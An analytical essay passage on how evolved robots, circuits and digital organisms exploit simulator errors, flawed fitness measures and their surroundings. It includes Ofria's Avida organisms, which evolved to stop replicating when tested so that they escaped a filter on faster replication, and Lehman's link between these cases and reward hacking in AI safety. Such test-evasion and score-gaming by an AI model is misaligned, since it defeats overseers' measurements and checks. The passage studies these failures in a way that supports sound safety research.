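The gap between simulated and real speed may also not follow a straight line. In Gecko, Snake and Spider, it shrank at first, as evolution replaced nearly random movements with gaits based on physics that the simulator models well. Real speed kept up with simulated speed until around the 50th generation and then fell behind. In Blokky, Salamander and Stingray, the gaits exploited the simulator from the start. The absolute difference then grows because simulated speed rises and real speed does not.

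Van Diggelen attributes the later rise in the first group to overfitting. That is hard to reconcile with Van Diggelen's other finding that the fastest controllers lost no more speed than the median ones, which suggests that overfitting did not cause the gap. This finding also counts against a strong version of Mouret and colleagues' trade-off, in which the controllers with the highest simulated scores should transfer worst.

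The gap depended more clearly on how the robot moved. The two robots that stepped had gaps of about 1 cm/s, while the four that slid, slipped or rolled had gaps of about 2 cm/s. Van Diggelen notes that six bodies are too few for a firm statistical conclusion, but the pattern fits the earlier diagnosis that simulators are least reliable for sliding contacts and unstable gaits.

Van Diggelen then evolved bodies and controllers together, with a penalty on vertical movement meant to discourage exploitation. The final populations shifted towards shapes for which the earlier trends predicted a smaller gap, but nobody built these robots to test that prediction. The penalty is also puzzling, because more vertical movement was associated with a smaller gap in Gecko and Spider.

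These results come from simple rhythmic controllers, and simulation can do more for walking robots than they suggest. Aljalbout and colleagues describe four-legged robots that walk very robustly over difficult terrain after training in simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel. Contacts are still among the main causes of the reality gap, though.

### A damaged robot that searches a store of gaits

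Damage can change a robot's dynamics after training. A fixed gait may then stop working, and a better simulator of the intact robot would not help. One remedy is to keep many gaits in reserve.

Cully and Mouret noted that when an evolutionary algorithm is teaching a robot to walk straight, it usually finds many useful gaits that turn, and discards them. Their algorithm keeps these gaits and uses the transferability approach to favour those that should work on the real machine. With a few dozen short trials on a six-legged robot, it produced a repertoire of gaits that let the robot get to every point in its reachable space.

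In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used a store of this kind to help a robot recover from injury. The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers defined its gait. The researchers sorted gaits by the proportion of time each leg spent on the ground, with five levels per leg, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types.

An algorithm called MAP-Elites searched for the fastest gait of each type in a simulation of the undamaged robot. It started with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly picked a stored gait, changed it at random and simulated the result. It kept the new gait if it had no stored gait of that type or if the new one was faster. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, it had stored roughly 13,000 gaits with their predicted performance.

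When the robot's performance drops sharply, a second search begins, this time on the robot itself. It runs the most promising gait for five seconds, estimates the distance covered from an onboard depth camera, and revises the predictions for that gait and similar ones. The revised prediction for a gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p).

P(x) is the performance stored for that gait. The vector m holds the measured performance of the gaits tried so far, and p holds the stored predictions for them. The factor kᵀK⁻¹ gives more influence to trials of similar gaits. For example, if a gait that relies heavily on the left middle leg is much slower than predicted, the predictions for other gaits that use that leg also fall. The search can therefore avoid gaits that rely on a missing leg without diagnosing the damage.

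The robot next tries the gait with the highest μ(x) + 0.05σ(x), where σ(x) is the uncertainty of the prediction. The search stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the best performance still predicted for any gait, or after 20 trials. It reached the 20-trial limit in only 2 of 240 experiments.

The researchers compared the gaits it found with a standard hand-designed gait, in which three legs push while the other three swing forward:

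| Condition of the robot | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by the search (median, m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The paper's claim of recovery in under two minutes holds for most runs, although the 95th percentile was 134 seconds. The store was essential, since a standard search through the 36 numbers found no working gait without it in simulated comparisons.

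*A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) points out that the method's store suits only one particular robot and may not cover every kind of damage, and that the user chooses the 90% threshold without a rigorous justification. That threshold also falls as the predictions fall, so the search stops at a slower gait when the damage is worse.

### Whether the goal is in the gait or in the search

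Each stored gait is a fixed rhythm, like those of the four-legged robot. If a leg breaks, the gait continues unchanged, however little ground the robot covers. But when damage stops a gait from working, the complete system finds other movements that lead to the same outcome, which is the practical test for attributing a goal. The goal therefore belongs to the outer loop, which measures distance and replaces gaits that no longer carry the robot far enough.

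A second experiment by Cully and colleagues supports this reading. They gave a robotic arm with eight joints a store of more than 11,000 positions, selected for spreading the bend evenly across the joints. After damaging the arm, they searched the same store for a position that would bring the gripper over a bin, no longer counting how evenly the joints bent. Reaching the bin had played no part in ranking the stored positions, and it became the arm's goal simply because the researchers gave the search a different measure.

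The store still limits what the search can achieve. In 12 of 14 damage conditions, the gripper came within 5 cm of the bin's centre in every run, but in the other two it did so in only 60% and 80% of runs. These were skill failures, because the search was still minimising the distance to the bin but the store did not contain the solutions for those two conditions.

The loop and its store could also count as a single policy, because together they use measured distances to choose the next gait. That policy keeps its goal through the loss of two legs, but people wrote the goal into the loop, and evolution supplied only the gaits. The experiment is good evidence that a system can keep a goal through a drastic change in dynamics if it continues to measure the outcome and can try new ways to achieve it. It provides little evidence about whether selection on outcomes alone would produce such a system.

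Even the explicit goal was measured distance, which could differ from the distance walked. Some damage made the robot flip over, and the camera software then sometimes recorded several metres of travel. The researchers set every reading below zero or above two metres to zero. Without that correction, the search could have selected a gait that flipped the robot onto its back.

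## An evolved circuit that depended on its chip and its temperature

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved an electronic circuit at the University of Sussex. Thompson measured every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulator, so simulator errors could not mislead selection.

Thompson, Harvey and Husbands had already argued in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that a detailed simulation of semiconductor physics may be as slow as real trials, or not feasible at all. Thompson also wanted selection to be free to use effects that engineers normally design out. People design complex circuits by splitting them into parts and restricting how the parts interact, but an algorithm that only measures results does not need those restrictions.

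### The chip and the task

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). It has an array of 64 × 64 cells, and its memory determines what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes signals from. Rewriting the memory turns the chip into a different circuit. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so the genotype was a string of 1,800 bits.

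The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock or with resistors and capacitors, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while the tones have periods of about 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. The circuit therefore had to produce slow timing from much faster parts, which many people thought impossible.

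The algorithm started with 50 random genotypes. In each generation it copied the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. To test a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

fitness = (1/10) · |k₁ Σ_{t∈S₁} i_t − k₂ Σ_{t∈S₁₀} i_t|.

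Here i_t is the total for burst t, S₁ is the set of 1 kHz bursts and S₁₀ is the set of 10 kHz bursts. A circuit scored well if its average output differed strongly between the tones. Because the formula took the absolute value of the difference, either tone could produce the high output.

Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit copying its input would score zero. With both constants at 1, small measurement effects gave such circuits a score that evolution could not improve on. Earlier experiments had failed because their scoring depended only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements earned no credit.

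### How the circuit developed

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still roughly a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz only |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz but with rapid glitches |
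| 3,500 | Correct for both tones, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct for both tones, without the spikes |

By generation 1,400, the neat response to 1 kHz had disappeared and the circuits were starting to respond differently to 10 kHz. The output later switched polarity, which did not lower the score. Thompson saw no further change after about generation 4,100 and took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The run lasted two to three weeks, mostly because each test took five seconds.

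The strange waveforms show how far the circuit was from conventional design. Engineers treat the cells of an FPGA as logic gates that output either 0 or 1. The cells are really groups of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, but digital design rules allow engineers to ignore this. Thompson's experiment did not enforce those rules, so the evolved circuit could use the full analogue behaviour of the transistors.

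### Cells without a wired path to the output

Thompson first traced every path that led to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on such a path. A program then picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at 0 or 1, and kept it fixed if the circuit performed just as well as before. The program missed some very small losses in performance, so Thompson also watched an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch rare spikes.

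Thompson was left with 32 cells that he could not fix at a constant value without harming performance. Some of them had no wired path through which they could affect the circuit's output. Fixing one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Fixing the computed output of another cell, at the bottom right, severely damaged performance, even though that output was connected to nothing. Two active signals also passed through this cell on their way elsewhere.

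Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells might influence their neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but neither explanation was certain. The cells lie on or beside signal paths whose timing is critical, and changing the delays on those paths in a simulation produces similar faults, so the cells probably act by slightly altering the timing.

The source of the slow timing is also uncertain. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes it as a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance, which is the unintended storage of charge in a circuit's wires and components. Any such property can vary with temperature and between pieces of silicon.

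### A warmer chip and a colder one

During evolution, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. At 31.2 °C, it could also distinguish frequencies closer together than those used during evolution, which were near 1 and 10 kHz. Its output was steadily low at every tested frequency up to 1.6 kHz, alternated between low and high from there to 4.5 kHz, and was steadily high from 4.5 kHz upwards.

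Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. These temperatures were 6.8 °C above and 2.7 °C below the range during the circuit's evolution. At 43.0 °C, the circuit's output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C, its output for the 1 kHz tone rose to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time.

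The circuit worked perfectly across a 10 °C range and still gave the right output most of the time at both temperatures tested outside that range. Retellings often make it sound more fragile. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, says the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab, which a reader could easily take to mean one exact temperature.

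The errors were gradual because heating raised the frequencies at which the output switched, and cooling lowered them. The circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. Once the shift exceeded the safety margin, one of the two tones fell into the band where the output alternated.

The circuit's failure is more simply described as a partial skill failure than as pursuit of a proxy goal, because the circuit cannot detect a wrong output or try another method. It still responded differently to low and high tones, but less reliably for the two it had evolved to tell apart. One could also say that it had only ever compared its input with an internal time interval, which happened to separate those two tones during evolution, and that this comparison was something like a proxy goal.

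### Recovery in another part of the chip

Cells on the same chip differ slightly in their delays and capacitances. To test whether the circuit relied on such differences, Thompson loaded the whole final population into a completely different 10 × 10 region of the chip. The circuit that had been fittest in the old region lost about 7% of its fitness. Another circuit scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the population again contained a perfect circuit. At five seconds per test, those generations would have taken about seven hours.

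Thompson then moved the new population back to the original region. The circuit that had been fittest in the new region performed worse there, but another in the population performed perfectly. A small amount of variation among related circuits was therefore enough for the population to cope with either region.

None of these circuits adapted by itself. As with the damaged six-legged robot, recovery came from a search that replaced what no longer worked. The robot ran its search while in use, but a product containing only Thompson's fittest circuit would have no population from which to evolve a replacement. The recovery shows that the selection process could meet the same target under new conditions, but not that the individual circuit had kept a goal.

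### Circuits that relied on their laboratory

Evaluating a policy on a real device fits it to the conditions there, which in Thompson's case were those of one corner of one chip over a few weeks. These conditions can also include nearby equipment that nobody considers part of the experiment. Bird and Layzell describe several examples from attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal.

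Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in many different ways through electronic switches. The target was a 25 kHz signal without the usual capacitors. Rewarding only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation did not work, because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of any output, even noise. For frequencies f above 60 Hz, the score was

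fitness = a + k · (f_min/f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the output amplitude, k is a scaling constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds. At or below 60 Hz, the score was simply a.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only weak signals with rapidly changing frequencies. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. Metal tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, served as an aerial. The radio signals were stable enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score.

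The radio receivers depended on both a weakness in the scoring and a radio signal from their surroundings. A longer measurement might have exposed them, even in the same room. They resemble exploits of simulation artifacts, except that the radio waves were real. Without a suitable signal, such a circuit would presumably lose its high score, however well its amplifier worked.

Other circuits depended on the laboratory in ways that better scoring alone might not have revealed. Some worked only while the oscilloscope used to observe them was plugged in, because it provided an electrical path to 0 volts. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They would start again, with the iron on or off, only if the computer set their switches again in the original order. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the output frequency of the real oscillators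 by up to 30%.

A controller in a simulation can rely only on effects in the program, including any its programmers did not intend. Bird and Layzell point out that a physical circuit may use any property of its surroundings that affects it. A designer therefore cannot list every condition to preserve. But a circuit that uses real physics does work where it evolved, and it may keep working as long as the conditions there last.

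Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found similar dependence in circuits evolved on modern chips. Such experiments had become difficult after Xilinx discontinued the type of chip Thompson used, because manufacturers stopped publishing what each configuration bit did. Other engineers later worked out the format for a cheap Lattice chip, which made the experiments possible again.

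Whitley and colleagues first loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a difference of about 6%. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and tried it on three others. Two gave no measurable output, and the third produced a completely different frequency of around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to 0 volts. Normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the chip produced output only once it had warmed up for several minutes.

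The comparison suggests that small differences between chips can stop one design from working without affecting another. But it covers only one evolved circuit, which was unsteady even on its own chip, with a frequency up to 100 Hz off target. Whitley and colleagues were still working on replicating Thompson's tone discriminator when they published. *Evolution in Materio* reports a looser variation on Thompson's task, in which a device evolved in a physical material distinguished 100 Hz from 5 kHz, although not every attempt succeeded.

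### Evolution on four chips at once

As a remedy, Thompson's 1996 paper outlined a plan to test every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) carried out a smaller version with four chips. *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* (Silva and Floriano, 2009) summarises the experiment.

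The four chips were of the same type as before but differed in manufacturer, temperature, power supply and interface, and the circuit occupied a different region on each. The task was again to distinguish 1 kHz from 10 kHz. A circuit's fitness was its score on the chip where it did worst, so good results on three chips could not make up for a failure on the fourth, as they could have under the average that Jakobi used for robots.

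The final circuit worked on all four chips and in every condition tested, even at −50 °C, and ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change of output. Its one shortcoming was that it took a few cycles of the input to respond to a new tone, when half a cycle could have been enough. A standard digital simulation reproduced its behaviour without fine adjustment, which is good evidence that the circuit no longer relied on the analogue peculiarities of any one chip.

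The varied conditions may not fully explain the result, because Thompson and Layzell also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal from a crystal outside the chips. Circuits could ignore the signal, but it offered a steady time reference that the 1996 circuit had lacked. Selection across four chips would favour a circuit that used this reference over one whose timing changed with temperature. Separating the two effects would require repeating the experiment on four chips without the clock and on one chip with it.

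## Digital creatures and organisms that exploited errors in their environments

Thompson's circuit depended on real physical effects that nobody had planned for. In a simulation, the physics is a program, and a mistake in it can reward movements that would achieve nothing in reality. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects first-hand accounts of such mistakes, most of which researchers had passed on only by word of mouth. The original papers on some of the experiments add details about the set-up and what evolved later.

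### Swimmers that gained energy from calculation errors

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. Each creature had a small neural network that moved its joints. Body and network evolved together, so selection could change a creature's shape as well as its movements. To evolve swimmers, Sims scored the creatures on their speed through simulated water.

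A simulator advances time in short steps and calculates new positions and speeds at each one. Sims first used the Euler method, which treats speed and acceleration as constant for the whole step. This assumption is nearly true of slow movements, but not of a body part that reverses direction every few steps.

A weight on a spring is the simplest example of what can go wrong. If the step has length h and the weight oscillates with angular frequency ω, the Euler method calculates its new position x′ and speed v′ as

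x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hω²x.

Each step multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω², whereas the energy of an ideal spring stays constant. Ten steps add about 0.1% to the energy of a slow oscillation with hω = 0.01, but multiply the energy of a fast one with hω = 0.5 by more than nine.

Sims's creatures exploited the same kind of error. According to the collection, some of them swam at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. When Sims selected for jumping, other creatures knocked the corners of two of their own blocks together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

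Sims fixed both errors and continued the experiments. The final simulator estimated its own error and adjusted the time step to keep the error small. Creatures that evolved there swam by paddling with flippers, wagging a tail or winding through the water like snakes.

### Soft robots that lengthened their own time step

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved simulated soft robots built from small cubes, usually with four materials available. Two of the materials swell and shrink rhythmically in opposite phases. The other two are passive, one soft and one stiff. Fitness was the distance the robot's centre of mass moved during ten of these cycles.

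To save computing time, the simulator set its time step with a rule of thumb that treated bodies with many cells as less stable and simulated them in shorter steps. Bodies with only a few cells got long steps, and selection reduced the robots to a few cells.

During a long time step, the tiny robots' lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected contact. The program then pushed them back out. Suppose this push works like a spring of stiffness k. A cell moving down at speed v can sink by up to vΔt in a time step of length Δt, and the push can then give it up to ½k(vΔt)² of energy. Doubling the time step could quadruple that energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground without walking.

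Sims's swimmers only moved in a way that suited a faulty rule, but these robots also made the rule worse by being small. The dynamics depended on the body, so selecting among bodies also selected among versions of the physics.

The researchers repaired the simulator by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum size of a robot and changing how the time step was calculated. The published robots, which presumably come from the repaired simulator, are much larger and move in more familiar ways. Cheney and colleagues ran each version of the experiment 35 times, for 1,000 generations each, and sorted the gaits into types. Some robots arch their backs and stretch like inchworms, while others push off with a large hind leg.

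One common type still moves by bouncing the back of its body up and down, so appearance alone doesn't show whether a gait exploits the simulator. Rerunning the same robot with a much shorter time step would be a better check, since a gait that doesn't exploit the simulator should still cover about the same distance.

### An aircraft brake that produced forces too large to store

In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved control software for a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. The aircraft hooks the cable, which pulls tape from two drums, and the software sets the brake pressure on the drums for each 10 metres of cable. It must stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. It must also keep the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 g and the forces on the cable and the aircraft's hook within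 limits. The fitness score adds up penalties for missing these requirements, so a perfect program scores zero.

Feldt expected slow progress, but according to the collection, nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no error in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. When it calculated the force at the moment the hook caught the cable, any number too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero. Braking violent enough to put enormous stress on a real aircraft therefore sometimes registered as zero force and was scored as perfectly gentle.

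The account is incomplete, because an aircraft with no force acting on it should not slow down. Perhaps the overflow affected the recorded stress but not every calculation of the aircraft's motion.

The published results are very different from those first programs. Feldt evolved 80 programs and tested each on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. On average they met all the requirements in 87% of cases, and the best did so in 96%. Many of the failures came from excessive deceleration or excessive force on the hook, which suggests that the simulator now registered large forces correctly. Feldt warns that the scoring environment must be free of errors because every evolved program depends on it.

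That warning also applies to a later conclusion. In a follow-up with 400 programs, Feldt (*Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, 1999) found that none exceeded the cable's limit of 360 kilonewtons, and suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. An overflow in the cable calculation would have produced the same observation. Nothing indicates that such an overflow remained, but an engineer would want to rule it out before buying the cheaper cable.

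### Repair as a regime change

Each of these repairs changed how actions led to results but kept the task the same. This was a regime change for any policy that had evolved before the repair. A twitching swimmer would presumably keep twitching in the corrected water, because its network had not changed, but it would no longer gain energy from calculation errors. Sims's creatures could sense joint angles, contact and light, but not their own speed, so their networks had no direct measure of whether the twitching still worked.

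The creatures were selected for speed, but the movement they evolved produced speed only under the faulty rule, so the ability they lost was an artifact of that rule. Their earlier success does not show that they aimed to reach another part of the water by whatever means worked.

The sound gaits came from renewed selection among new bodies and networks, which kept those that scored best under the corrected rules. Sims also used this procedure when there was no error to fix. He put an evolved water snake on land and continued its evolution until it crawled. Robots in the video game NERO evolved a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game engine and let them climb vertical walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots evolved to walk around the walls.

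None of these accounts describes what the old policies did in the repaired environment, so their failure can only be inferred from how the exploits worked. The inference is strong for the twitching swimmers, whose extra speed came from the error. It is weaker for Feldt's programs, since some of them might have stopped certain aircraft acceptably even when the simulator registered the forces correctly.

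Lehman (2019) notes in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that experiments in evolutionary robotics often examine a behaviour only in the situations used to evolve it, and the missing test reflects this habit. Researchers therefore know little about what the behaviour would be elsewhere. Testing the old policies before and after the repair would be easy in simulation, and could also show whether a few of them had learned something that still applied afterwards.

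### Correct physics with the wrong measure

Sims met a different problem when he tried to evolve walking. He scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Some turned somersaults to keep moving longer. The fault was in the score, which counted falling as locomotion; the simulator calculated the fall correctly.

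Sims kept the laws of motion the same but changed the test so that each creature settled on the ground before scoring began. A tall creature would still fall as fast as before, but the fall would no longer count toward its score.

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that did not move. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times higher than before, although they had not jumped.

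A behaviour exploits a bad measure, rather than faulty physics, if it would earn the same score in a perfect simulator. The falling tower would, but the twitching swimmer would not. Exploits of faulty physics tend to disappear on a real machine, whereas exploits of a bad measure can persist, so more accurate simulation does not fix a bad measure.

Some cases can be classed as either a badly specified fitness function or an error in a simulator. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Their model of the forces between atoms both simulated the physics and supplied the fitness score. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the model had failed to rule out. The physicists patched the model and tried again, but the new results broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The collection classes this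 as a badly specified fitness function. The case also shows that selecting again after a repair may find another error.

### Robot arms that succeeded with a disabled part

In two further experiments, the usual way of doing a task was no longer available, but the search still produced the required outcome. In one, a robot arm had to move a small box on a table. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites, the algorithm that built the six-legged robot's store of gaits, to search for many different controllers that together could move the box to as many places as possible.

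With a working gripper, the arm could pick up the box and throw it into a basket. The researchers then stopped the gripper from opening and closing, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found a way to open the gripper with the box. The arm pushed the box towards its own base, then swept across the table so fast that the impact forced the fingers apart and wedged the box between them. It could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

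In the other case, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated arm, OSCAR-6, to a target point in the air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. A bug had disabled the main motor, so the arm could not turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved networks slowly turned the elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia swung the whole robot round. They repeated this until the arm reached the target.

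The six-legged robot's store of gaits included a category for gaits in which the feet never touch the ground. The researchers thought this category was impossible to fill, but the search found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows.

In all three cases, selection still produced the outcome it rewarded when the usual means of achieving it were unavailable. As with Thompson's circuits, this is little evidence about any individual controller, because the forced grip and the elbow swing evolved after the gripper and the motor had stopped working. A controller evolved on the intact arm might well have kept sending commands to the motor after it stopped working.

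OSCAR-6's arm kept swinging until it reached the target, which suggests that its controllers responded to the target's position. But this is evidence of feedback under one set of dynamics, and it doesn't show what the controllers would have done under another.

### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

The digital organisms in Avida, a research platform for studying evolution, are short programs that copy themselves. Copying introduces mutations, and the organisms compete for space in the computer. Researchers don't have to write a fitness function, because programs that replicate faster leave more descendants, but they can still encourage particular abilities. The physicist Chris Adami presented the organisms with numbers and sped up the reproduction of those that could read them, with a bigger reward for those that could add them (Discover, 2005).

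Charles Ofria wanted to know how organisms cope with high mutation rates. They might succeed because they perform tasks that speed up replication, or because their code is robust to harmful mutations. To study robustness alone, he tried to prevent replication from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment. The system deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and kept the others in the population.

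Replication speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually traced this to the test environment, where he had never varied the input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate at all, then replicated quickly in the main population.

Ofria responded by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but speeds still rose, because organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program can do this by making a task depend on its random inputs, for example on whether a number is odd.

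A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a mutant performs a task with probability p, independently in the test and afterwards. It passes the test if it does not perform the task, so it passes with probability 1 − p. The chance that it passes and then performs the task on a given later occasion is p(1 − p). This is zero for an organism that always or never performs the task, and is highest, at one quarter, when p = ½. The real advantage could be larger because the system tested an organism only after a mutation, so exact copies of a mutant that had passed would inherit its speed without another test.

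Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication speeds in the population, along each line of descent, and removing any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. Because this method did not use a separate test environment, an organism could no longer escape removal by behaving differently in the test.

The collection compares the halted organisms to animals that play dead in front of a predator. The programs needed no notion of being under test, only a rule that stopped replication when they received certain numbers. Selection favoured this rule because organisms that had it left more descendants.

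Even so, these organisms differ from the creatures and robots that merely profited from a faulty rule, because their policy responded to the regime itself, with one behaviour for the test and another for the main environment. Halting in the test helped an organism's line go on replicating, but an observer who saw only the test would have thought the organism couldn't replicate, which would normally count as a skill failure. Poor performance in a test is therefore weak evidence of inability if selection has already acted on the results of that test.

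The changes to the test were themselves regime changes. Once the test inputs matched the normal ones, a rule tied to the old test numbers offered little protection, and selection replaced it with a tendency to perform the tasks only occasionally. Throughout these changes, organisms still gained an advantage by replicating faster than the filter was supposed to allow. As with the robot arms, selection kept producing new means to the same outcome, without any single organism having to find one.

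The collection lists this case among the badly specified fitness functions, but the label fits only loosely because the measurement of speed was accurate. Ofria's mistake was to assume that speed measured in one place would be the same in another.

### How far the anecdotes can be trusted

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection, chosen from 90 submitted after a call on the field's mailing lists. The collection can't show how often exploits occur, because nobody counted the experiments that ran without one. The call was also for surprising results, and whether a result is surprising depends on what the researcher expected.

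There is also an opposite bias, which probably makes exploits look rarer in the scientific literature than they are. Lehman, one of the organisers, observes that researchers tend to see an exploited fitness function as their own mistake, patch it while preparing the experiment, and publish only the version that works. The collection concludes that surprise is common in digital evolution, which is plausible, but the anecdotes can't establish a rate. It suggests a survey of practitioners as a next step.

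Some details may also be inaccurate. Several accounts appeared in print more than 20 years after the events, and good stories tend to lose their qualifications when retold, as happened with the temperature range of Thompson's circuit. Ofria's account has some support, because 13 years before the collection appeared, Discover described his practice of testing each mutant and killing the improved ones. But that report also relied on Ofria, and it described the aim more broadly, as stopping the organisms from adapting.

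A few well-explained cases are enough to show that exploits can happen. The swimmers' case is especially secure because anyone can derive the Euler method's energy error without relying on Sims's memory. The accounts of what happened after the repairs are much less detailed, usually a sentence or two, and cover the new creatures more than the old ones.

### What the field drew from these cases

The collection advises researchers to look, as an adversary would, for ways a policy could exploit apparently harmless design decisions, and to watch simulated solutions regularly instead of relying on their scores. A glance at the vibrating robots or the falling towers would have raised suspicion. Watching would have helped less with Ofria's organisms, because they behaved differently in the environment where he examined them. Feldt proposed deliberately using evolution to find bugs in software.

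Lehman connects the anecdotes to AI safety research, where "reward hacking" means maximising a score without achieving what its designer wanted. In simulation, researchers can usually deal with it by trial and error, though this takes time and computation. Trial and error is riskier when evolution runs on real machines among people. Simulators that look sound may also omit rare but dangerous situations, and circumstances may change after a controller goes into use.

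Lehman suggests letting evolution continue as circumstances change, so that selection keeps adjusting the policy to current conditions. In the repaired simulators, renewed selection produced real swimming and walking, which supports this idea. To compare methods, Lehman proposes generating environments whose properties shift over many generations and counting catastrophic failures. Lehman also suggests trusting a fitness function only in situations like those it was designed for. In unfamiliar situations, the system could request human guidance or hand control to a policy already known to be safe.

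Continued evolution is riskier on a physical robot than in simulation. Sims could discard any number of simulated creatures that fell over or went nowhere, but a physical robot has to try out each new variant itself, and Lehman points out that a mutation of a safe controller may not be safe. A walking robot that has lost some of its speed in the move from simulation to reality might fall and break during the search for a better gait.

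## A game controller evolved inside a learned simulation

Sims's creatures and Feldt's programs exploited simulators written by programmers, who could find and repair the faults. A neural network can also learn to simulate an environment from recordings, and researchers call such a network a world model. Its errors are harder to repair because no single line of code causes them. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) evolved a controller for a video game entirely inside a world model and then tested it in the real game.

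### The game and the three parts

The game was a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooter Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games exceeds 750.

The system had three parts. An image compressor reduced each frame to 64 numbers, z. A recurrent network kept a memory of earlier frames, called its hidden state, h. From z, h and the player's action, it predicted whether the player would die and gave a probability distribution for the next z, from which the program drew one at random. The controller chose each action a with a weighted sum of z and h, a = W[z h]. It had 1,088 weights, while the other two parts had about six million between them.

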